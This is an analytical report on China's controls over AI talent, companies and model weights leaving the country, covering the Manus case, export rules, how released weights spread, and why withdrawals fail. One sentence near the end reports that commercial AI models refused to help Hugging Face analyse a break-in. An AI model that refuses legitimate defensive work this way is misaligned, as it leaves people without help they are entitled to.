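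All three data sets predate the 2026 approval system, so they can't show its effect. The system could easily reduce returns, because a researcher in California who moves to Beijing now risks losing the freedom to leave again. The Straits Times also suggests that engineers with international ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers, before they are important enough for officials to notice. The limits keep today's senior staff in China, but the country may lose some of the people who would have replaced them.

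### The Manus case

Butterfly Effect, the parent of Manus, made the best-documented attempt by a Chinese AI company to leave China. It started there in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports. Two months later it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated in Singapore. The move let it get around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). The company may therefore not have moved mainly to avoid Beijing's control.

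Meta agreed to buy Manus in late December 2025 for more than $2 billion. In January, Chinese regulators including the commerce ministry (MOFCOM), the planning ministry (NDRC) and the antitrust authority began reviewing the deal. In March, the authorities stopped two of the co-founders from leaving China, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. CISTEC notes that press reports named the chief executive as one of them. The founders had moved the company abroad, but the state could still stop them from leaving because they were in China during the review.

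In April the NDRC prohibited the foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to cancel Meta's purchase. Meta had said the deal fully complied with the law. Someone briefed on the NDRC's thinking told the Financial Times that undoing a completed deal was hard, and that the order was mainly a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi and Trump.

That prediction was too sceptical. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. The South China Morning Post reported in *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) that Manus told users on 11 August that it was returning to independence and would delete some users' data dating from 29 December, when Meta acquired the company, onwards. It is unclear whether the two founders can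 travel freely again.

Accounts differ on how completely Manus had left China. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a New York Times report that Manus's developers were still in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the purchase, which would mean the company had moved mostly on paper. The South China Morning Post and The Decoder report that it did relocate, with layoffs in China and a core team in Singapore. The second account fits the company's history better. IBTimes UK attributes Beijing's claim to the technology's origins in China, and if the second account is right, the claim did not depend on where the staff worked.

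Meta also had good reason not to fight a Chinese order. It reported more than $18 billion of revenue from China in 2024, nearly all from Chinese companies that advertise to people abroad. A model developer's foreign customers would have less to lose, and those who have downloaded an open model don't depend on Beijing's goodwill in this way.

The NDRC could return Manus's shares and cut off Meta's access to Manus's systems, but Meta's engineers would still know what they had learned during several months of working with the company's technology, which Meta had already built into some of its products.

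Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, concluded that founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". But not every company that left has had to return. HeyGen, an AI video company, started in Shenzhen, moved to Los Angeles and in 2024 raised $60 million in a round that Benchmark also led. Beijing is not known to have objected. HeyGen left earlier than Manus and had not agreed to a sale to an American technology giant, so a company that leaves quietly while small may still have a better chance of staying abroad than Manus did.

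### Transfers to a foreign owner under Announcement 48

In Manus's case Beijing relied on its power to review foreign investment. Announcement 48 gives it a second means, under export law. Since 16 October a company has had to register before a foreign party becomes the owner or "actual controller" of listed technology in China. For now the company only has to inform MOFCOM. Once the final catalogue takes effect, such a transfer would need a licence if the technology is restricted, and would be illegal if it is prohibited.

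ChinaTalk thinks this effectively writes the Manus case into the rules, and that moving a company's registration abroad would no longer take it out of Chinese jurisdiction. For a sale like Manus's, the main change would be that MOFCOM learns of the transfer beforehand, whereas the NDRC had to reverse a purchase that had already gone through. The rule could also apply to the earlier step of moving to Singapore. If a new Singaporean parent takes over code written in Beijing, the technology arguably passes to a foreign owner then, even if the same founders own the parent.

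The rule still has gaps. It covers only listed technology, so a start-up whose agent falls below the draft's performance levels could leave without registering. A foreign investor who buys 10% of a laboratory doesn't become its controller. It's unclear whether the rule covers a founder who emigrates and changes citizenship while keeping his shares, because the published descriptions don't define "actual controller". The lawyers 刘 and colleagues had already observed in April that regulators looked beyond formal changes of ownership when reviewing core AI technology, so a clever share structure probably wouldn't help him much.

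Other rules cover some of these gaps. Since 1 July, China's outbound-investment regulations have applied to technology that a company moves abroad through licensing, technical services or contributions in exchange for shares. Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* explains that officials can review sensitive cases for security risks and order an investor to stop or sell its stake. Beijing has also told Moonshot, ByteDance and the start-up StepFun that they need approval before accepting American capital, IBTimes UK reports. In July, officials discussed wider limits on who may fund Chinese AI companies, according to TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*.

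In answers published by 凤凰网, MOFCOM offers an automatic licence for open-sourcing a model but does not mention one for a change of owner. A laboratory that wants to sell itself to a foreign buyer would therefore face tighter control than one that wants to open-source its best model. This makes sense if Beijing's main concern is keeping the companies, because a company whose model is public can still train the next one in China.

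### Files, know-how and companies

People who worry that AI technology will leave China may mean any of three things, and travel limits affect each of them differently.

| What leaves | How it can leave | What travel limits do | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | Upload from any connected computer | Almost nothing | Company security, fear of punishment |
| The know-how to train a successor | Researchers who move, papers, remote conversations | Stop listed people from moving | Export rules on technical services, employment contracts |
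| A company's legal seat | A new parent company abroad, or a sale | Keep the founders within reach | Investment reviews, Announcement 48 |

Stopping an employee at the border does not prevent a release if the employee has already sent the model's weights abroad. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes, which an employee in Beijing could send abroad in about twelve and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The heavily compressed version would take about three hours.

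The officer would still have kept him available for punishment, which is the main way travel limits help Beijing control releases. Fear of punishment deters a founder much less if he can upload a model and fly to Singapore the same evening. If he, his wife and his children need permission for every trip, he has to expect to be in China when the authorities react.

Know-how is harder to move than a file because it is spread across many people. It includes which data to use, how to keep a long training run stable and which ideas have already failed. Open-weight developers rarely publish their training data or code, so a senior researcher who leaves takes knowledge that an open release would not reveal. This may explain why Beijing tightened its travel limits in the same year that it offered open releases an easy licence. The travel limits are poor evidence that officials want to stop those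 releases.

Travel limits are most effective at keeping know-how in the country, but only for people on the list. A junior engineer can still leave, and a listed one can explain a method to a colleague abroad in a video call. Export law could apply to the call. Jincheng Tongda & Neal note that the draft covers training methods as well as complete models, and that a technical service can count as an export. In practice, officials would rarely find out what the two researchers said. For strategic minerals, MOFCOM has asked the public to report illegal transfers of know-how through jobs and consultancy, according to Zhong Lun, but there is no known equivalent for AI.

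Moving only a company's legal registration abroad does the least to protect a release from state interference, because the police can still reach the engineers and computers that stay in China. A founder who wants real independence also has to move the team, and travel restrictions can make that difficult.

### Could a team abroad publish a frontier model?

If officials told a laboratory not to publish a finished model and its founder decided to publish it from abroad, he would need permission to travel, and transferring the weights to a new foreign company could be an illegal export. Manus took months to relocate even when nobody in Beijing was trying to stop it. If the founder could get the files out secretly, he could just as easily upload them to Hugging Face from his office, so leaving would protect him from arrest but not make the upload easier.

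Training a new model abroad would avoid the problem of the files. The largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and in a large training run it might achieve 40% of that. With 5,000 chips, a run of this size would take

2 × 10^25 ÷ (5,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days. That is 14 million chip-hours, which would cost $28 million at an illustrative rent of $2 an hour. Manus's $75 million could have paid for that run. But the final run is only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that most of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work. A team abroad would also have to pay salaries that compete with those of American laboratories, and it would be up against well-funded companies like DeepSeek.

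Leaving China could make computing power easier to get. American chip controls apply to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, even when their data centres are elsewhere, so a laboratory that cut all its Chinese ties might be able to buy chips it can't get at home. American investors would also be easier to approach. These incentives to leave would grow if Washington tightened its controls further, but American officials might not quickly trust a team that had just arrived from Beijing.

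Recruiting the team is probably the hardest part. A frontier model takes dozens of experienced people, and the most experienced are the most likely to be on the approval list. Those who get out may leave behind parents, spouses or children, and the September rules make it harder for some of those relatives to follow. Even without an explicit threat, a researcher in that position would think carefully before defying Beijing. The best recruits would be Chinese researchers who have lived abroad for years and have their families with them. Sheehan and Zhuang's results suggest there are many of them, but most already have good jobs in American universities and companies.

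A cheaper option is to take a Chinese model that is already public and train it further, as Moonshot did with K3. DeepSeek put the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, not counting V3 itself. Chinese export law could do little to stop such a project, because the new weights would never have been in China. A small group abroad could therefore improve on an old Chinese release within months. The group would find it much harder to match a new flagship that Beijing had blocked from release, because it would lack that model's better pretraining.

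A founder who manages to leave China might still not publish weights. Manus and HeyGen both sell services rather than give models away, and a company that has just lost its Chinese customers, staff and investors needs income quickly.

The bigger risk for Beijing is an employee who already works abroad. Under the draft, laboratories would automatically get licences to put restricted models on their own servers overseas or to use foreign resources for joint research. Both arrangements help companies that are short of chips at home, but they can also give people in Singapore or Malaysia access to unreleased weights. One of those people could publish a model without crossing a Chinese border or recruiting anyone.

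## Copies on foreign servers and the limits of withdrawal

If a company publishes weights that Chinese officials wanted to keep in the country, officials can order the company to take them down, and the company can delete its own page in minutes. Deleting the page does not remove copies that other people have made, and most of those people live outside Chinese jurisdiction. Withdrawal can still make a model harder to find and cut off support for it. Whether that is enough depends on why officials wanted the weights withdrawn.

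### How one upload becomes many copies

After a laboratory uploads a flagship model to Hugging Face, companies, researchers and cloud providers download the files to their own machines. Some users create mirrors by uploading the files again under their own accounts. Others share them over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others. No single company hosts the files in a torrent, so nobody can delete every copy from one place.

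After a model's weights are released, others make altered versions, including compressed copies that store each weight with fewer bits and lose some accuracy. These versions keep most of the original's abilities, and its developer can't delete them.

Copying even a very large model doesn't take long. The October export draft would restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters. If somebody compresses a model of that size to 4 bits per parameter, it takes up

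2 × 10^12 × 4 bits = 8 × 10^12 bits = 1 terabyte.

A connection of 10 gigabits per second can copy the model in about 13 minutes. The first downloaders may have to fetch a larger version, because developers often publish the weights at 16 bits per parameter.

| Connection at full speed | 4 bits per parameter (1 terabyte) | 16 bits per parameter (4 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second (data centre) | 13 minutes | 53 minutes |
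| 1 gigabit per second (fast office or home) | 2 hours 13 minutes | 8 hours 53 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second (ordinary home) | 22 hours | 3.7 days |

Real downloads are slower, because hosting sites limit speeds and disks can only write data so fast. But if everyone with the small version made one more copy every 13 minutes, a single copy would become 16 in less than an hour, each small enough to fit on a portable drive.

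Little more than a week after DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, counted over 500 derivative models on the site, with 2.5 million downloads between them. Many were probably based on the small models that DeepSeek released alongside R1, since few people could run the full 671-billion-parameter version. Even so, an order to DeepSeek to take down its models at that point would have left more than 500 pages online that the company didn't control.

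The numbers for a whole family of models are much larger. Jordamøn counted 113,000 variants of Qwen in April 2026, and by August there were more than 150,000, according to a Hugging Face report that TMTPost summarised. Individual users' uploads accounted for 850.8 million, or 13.9%, of 2025 downloads of models less than a year old, according to a chart reproduced in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*. Some of these uploads are original models, but many are compressed or altered versions of somebody else's.

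### Checking that a copy is genuine

Someone who gets a model from a stranger can use a file hash to check that nobody has tampered with it. A program runs the whole file through a fixed calculation that produces a short string of characters. With SHA-256, the usual method, the string has 64 characters. If one bit of the file changes, the string comes out completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same string as the first.

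Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file. Anyone who recorded a file's hash before the model was withdrawn can compare it with the hash of a copy from a torrent or a foreign server. If the two match, the copy is exact, no matter who supplied it, so users no longer need the developer's official page to verify it.

A hosting site could also use hashes to block re-uploads. This would catch exact copies but miss any that a user had compressed or split into files differently, because those have new hashes. For the same reason, a hash can't show that a compressed version is faithful to the original unless someone trustworthy made that version and published its hash.

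### Orders inside China

Beijing has the most power over the developer and Alibaba's ModelScope. Officials can order either to delete a model and can punish a refusal. The developer can also delete the model from foreign sites such as Hugging Face, where it controls its own account.

Removing the developer's page would break many programs that automatically fetch the model from it. But under Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), when a user cancels an account, the site doesn't delete copies that other users have made. The developer would have to request the removal of each copy.

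ModelScope matters mainly to people in China. Semafor's *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* cites a ChinaTalk report that Hugging Face had been fully unavailable in the country since at least 12 September 2023. If officials block Hugging Face and remove a model from ModelScope, ordinary users in China lose the two obvious sources, but users abroad are almost unaffected. That might help the state limit domestic misuse, but it would do little as an export control, which is supposed to keep technology from foreigners.

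### Asking Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a Delaware corporation, and Fortune's *It's official* (2026) describes it as a New York start-up. Its terms put disputes under New York law and in New York courts. A Chinese ministry can't give Hugging Face a binding order the way it can order Alibaba to remove a page from ModelScope.

The Chinese state can still ask Hugging Face to remove a model, and the company is free to agree. Under its terms, Hugging Face may remove content "at any time, at our sole discretion" if it has a concern. Users also promise that their uploads don't break applicable laws. If a laboratory published a model without a required Chinese export licence, MOFCOM could argue that the upload broke that promise. Hugging Face would then have to decide whether Chinese export law counts as applicable and whether to enforce it.

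Hugging Face has removed material that Beijing would dislike, but not, as far as anyone knows, at Beijing's request. In 2023 it took down several models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder said that one model broke its underlying software's terms, which banned political uses, and that impersonation without consent broke the site's own rules. Similar models of President Biden stayed up. Hugging Face's public log, *takedown-notices* (2022), attributes one notice about a Xi voice model to the software's author. A Chinese request would therefore have a better chance of succeeding if it came with a private party's complaint that fits the site's rules.

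Enforcement is patchy even where the rules are clear. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 whose creator advertised it for cyberattacks, but other versions with weakened safeguards from the same account stayed online (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Hugging Face hosts almost 3 million public models, so it can't easily find every model derived from a given one.

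Hugging Face's decisions may change under a new owner. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion and promised that the site would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder". The deal should close in the first half of 2027, but American antitrust officials have asked whether it would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report published by NDTV.

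Nvidia would be easier for Beijing to pressure, because it has long sold chips in China and China's market regulator has investigated it under antitrust law. But Nvidia also has a strong reason to refuse. Estrada (2026) calculates that Nvidia is paying about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue, and concludes that Nvidia wants the site's central position in open-source AI more than the site's current business. Deleting popular models at the request of a foreign government would damage that position.

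Washington is better placed than Beijing to get a model removed from Hugging Face, which would have to obey an American ban. American media have reported that the US government is considering a ban on Chinese open models, and Yuyuan Tantian repeated the report in July. Copies in Singapore or Brazil would remain even if Hugging Face removed the models.

### Foreign cloud companies

For the largest models, cloud companies may matter more than the sites that host model files. Most people depend on a cloud company to run such a model because running it at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware, as Webster notes. If every major cloud company dropped one of these models, its files would survive but most of its users would lose access.

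Withdrawing a model from foreign servers is hard because American cloud companies adopt new releases quickly. Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 within about ten days of its release. Beijing can threaten these companies' business in China, but many smaller hosts have no business there. A host that kept offering the model would also gain customers from those that dropped it.

A developer with a restrictive licence may have more influence over foreign hosts than the government does. A large cloud company needs an agreement with Moonshot before it sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Webster reports that Alibaba also sought a share of outside hosts' revenue from Qwen 3.8. If officials ordered these developers to end such agreements, hosts might have to stop offering the models, depending on what the contracts allow. Hosts need no such agreement for models under the MIT License or Apache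 2.0. More than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences, according to a Hugging Face count reported by TMTPost.

### Whether a developer can revoke a licence

Apache 2.0 grants users a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence, provided that they keep to its conditions, such as passing on the licence text. The patent licence is also irrevocable, except that a user who sues someone for patent infringement over the software loses it. A developer can publish the next version under different terms, or stop publishing, but people who received a version released under Apache 2.0 keep their rights to it.

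The MIT License has no clause on revocation. Some lawyers have argued that a developer can therefore withdraw it, because a free permission is not a contract that binds both sides. American courts would probably protect someone who had relied on the licence, for instance by building a product on the model. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court recognised that people who give software away still gain economically from it, which weakens the argument that the developer received nothing in return. No leading case has decided whether a developer can revoke the licence for model weights.

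Under Hugging Face's terms, anyone who makes a page public also grants other users an irrevocable licence to reproduce and distribute its contents through the site's services. A mirror on Hugging Face would therefore have some protection even if the MIT License turned out to be revocable, though the terms wouldn't obviously cover a torrent.

Users' rights under the licence would be less secure if the release broke Chinese law. A Chinese court might treat the licence as void because the company had no right to export the model. Neither MIT nor Apache 2.0 specifies a governing law, so a foreign court would first have to decide whether Chinese law applied. But a court would have little sympathy for a developer that deliberately published a model under a permissive licence and then sued people for using it.

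### Copyright claims

A developer could send Hugging Face a copyright notice. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes the procedure. The site can disable a model after a valid notice, and the uploader can respond with a counter-notice. If the complainant doesn't then take legal action within 14 US business days, US copyright law lets the site restore the files.

The developer would also have to show that it owns a copyright. This is uncertain, because American law protects only works with a human author, and an automated calculation produces the weights. People choose the data and the training method, but no court has settled whether that is enough. If weights have no copyright, nobody needs the licence to copy them.

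A permissive licence further weakens a takedown claim. In October 2022, Stability AI complained to Hugging Face after its partner Runway uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model both companies had helped develop. Stability soon withdrew the complaint, and the model stayed online.

The company would have a better case after a leak, because it would never have given anyone permission to share the model. It could also claim theft of trade secrets. Courts can order known holders to delete stolen files, but they can do little about anonymous people on a peer-to-peer network.

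### Chinese export law in a foreign court

If MOFCOM itself sued in New York or London, arguing that an illegal export entitled China to have the copies destroyed, it would face an old rule that courts don't enforce another country's penal laws. Many courts extend the rule to tax laws and other laws by which a state exercises its own authority, and export controls fit that description well.

New Zealand tried something similar with physical objects when it sued in London to recover five carved Māori panels. A dealer had exported them without permission, and the collector George Ortiz had put them up for auction at Sotheby's. The Court of Appeal ruled against New Zealand in 1982, partly because it would not enforce this kind of export law for a foreign state. The House of Lords upheld the result on the narrower ground that New Zealand had never seized the panels and so didn't own them. New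 Zealand got the panels back in 2014, after paying for them.

The same English court was more helpful to Iran in 2007, when Iran claimed that it already owned the antiquities it wanted back. China doesn't own a private laboratory's weights. In both English cases, the country also sought only a few unique objects from a known holder. China would need orders against thousands of people in dozens of countries, and everyone it missed could make more copies. The draft's exemption for technology already in the public domain would give the people holding copies another argument.

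### Models that developers withdrew

Beijing is not publicly known to have ordered a laboratory to withdraw a leading open model, so the evidence comes from models withdrawn for other or unknown reasons.

The closest Chinese example is Alibaba's Qwen-7B. Alibaba released it on both ModelScope and Hugging Face in early August 2023, according to TechNode's *Alibaba open sources two large models with 7 billion parameters* (2023). By about mid-September, users couldn't find the official weights on Hugging Face. In *Qwen base model weights*, a discussion started by conceptofmind, one user reported a promise in Qwen's chat channel to restore them as soon as possible. Another user uploaded a copy before the official weights were restored.

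Other mirrors appeared within days of each other. Featherless' *tangger/Qwen-7B-Chat* (2023) still offers a "temporary backup" of the chat version that somebody uploaded on 13 September. The next day, an account called JustinLin610 re-uploaded the chat version to another page, according to the file history in bibimbap's *Qwen-7B-Chat* (2023). Lin Junyang, then a leading developer of Qwen, uses that name online, so a member of Alibaba's team may have helped to keep the model available. Another copy, openerotica's *Qwen-7b*, came from a private user's page on ModelScope, so the model had also survived on Alibaba's own site.

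The official page later returned with its August file history intact (Qwen, 2023). On 25 September Alibaba released a larger model, Qwen-14B, on both sites, according to a copy of its news log on Ecosyste.ms.

Nobody has explained the gap. It fell within weeks of China's new rules on generative AI services and in the same period as the block on Hugging Face. Alibaba opened its chatbot to the public on 13 September after getting official approval. Caution about regulators is a plausible reason for the gap, but a technical problem with the files would have looked the same from outside. In September 2024, Qwen's pages on the code-sharing site GitHub also vanished, and Willison (2024) learned that this was an accident. Alibaba fixed the problem by 5 September, and Qwen's Hugging Face page stayed up throughout.

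Western cases show more clearly what happens when a developer deliberately withdraws a model. In April 2024 a Microsoft team published WizardLM-2 under an Apache 2.0 licence and took it down almost at once, because it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the model, and they put it back on Hugging Face. Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024. Programs that relied on it broke, and their users switched to a mirror.

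Advance warning makes a withdrawal even less effective. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models of real people, many of which users had used to make non-consensual pornography. Users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and moved the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If Beijing revealed that it was considering withdrawing a model, people would probably rush to copy it too.

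The best-known failure to recall a model is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown notices to Hugging Face and GitHub, but the files kept circulating. By the middle of March, hobbyists had the smallest version running on laptops, and Stanford researchers had published Alpaca, a chatbot they built on it. In July Meta itself released the next generation openly.

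Meta couldn't withdraw its model from circulation, even though it had a stronger legal position than most Chinese laboratories would have. It had never given the public permission to share the weights, it could sue in its home courts, and it was complaining to American sites.

### What a withdrawal can still achieve

Most users are less determined than the people who build archives, and many casual users would rather choose another model than look for a mirror and check its hash. *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (baeke.info, 2026) cites a mid-2026 Hugging Face analysis which found that 1.5% of the models on the site receive 99.2% of all downloads. A developer that deletes a famous model's page therefore removes the model from the few places where most people look. The openerotica copy of Qwen-7B had only two downloads in the month shown on its page.

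The developer can also stop improving the open model. Alibaba did this with its Wan video generators, although it never withdrew the older weights. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 were open and had over 30 million downloads, but Alibaba sold version 2.5 and its successors only as a service. Jordamøn reports that more than 100 developers backed an unsuccessful request for the 2.5 weights. People still share modified versions of the old models, but nobody outside Alibaba can apply its later improvements to them.

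Businesses have the most reason to care about developer support. A bank that runs a model without it has to fix faults itself, and the bank's lawyers may worry about using a model that the Chinese government has declared illegal to export. A withdrawal could therefore end much of a model's commercial use abroad, even if every copy survived.

Withdrawing a model would do far less to stop misuse, because criminals don't need support or a clean legal record, and they need only one working copy. Defenders also benefit from running copies that no developer can switch off. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in in July 2026, commercial models refused to help analyse the attack, so the company ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports.

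### How fast old weights lose value

Copies that a withdrawal can't remove would still matter less as newer models replaced them. Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 101 days after GLM-5.3. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max 95 days after it published the weights of Qwen 3.8, and Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro about three months after Kimi K3. At this pace, a flagship stops being its developer's best model after roughly 100 days.

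Open models' hacking ability has improved at least as fast. K3.1 Pro came out ten weeks after GLM-5.3 and scored about twenty points higher on ExploitBench, so an attacker who wanted the best open model would have had good reason to switch.

Old weights can stay useful in ordinary products for much longer. DeepSeek V3 was already about 15 months old when Rakuten launched the Japanese model based on it. These few cases suggest that a flagship loses its lead within three or four months but keeps much of its practical value for more than a year.

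A model can drop in the rankings without becoming less dangerous. GLM-5.3 can still do everything it could do in August. It becomes less dangerous only as software makers repair the flaws it can find and defenders get better tools. Some of that happens quickly, but many organisations leave old software unpatched for years.

The 100-day figure also holds only if developers keep releasing newer weights. While the weights of GLM-5.4 and Qwen4-Max stay private, anyone who needs a downloadable model has to use an older one. American developers offer few substitutes at the largest sizes. In most months of 2026, their biggest new open model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, compared with 754 billion or more for the biggest Chinese one, according to the Hugging Face report. If Beijing withdrew a dangerous flagship and then blocked every successor, the copies already abroad could remain the strongest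 open weights in the world for some time.
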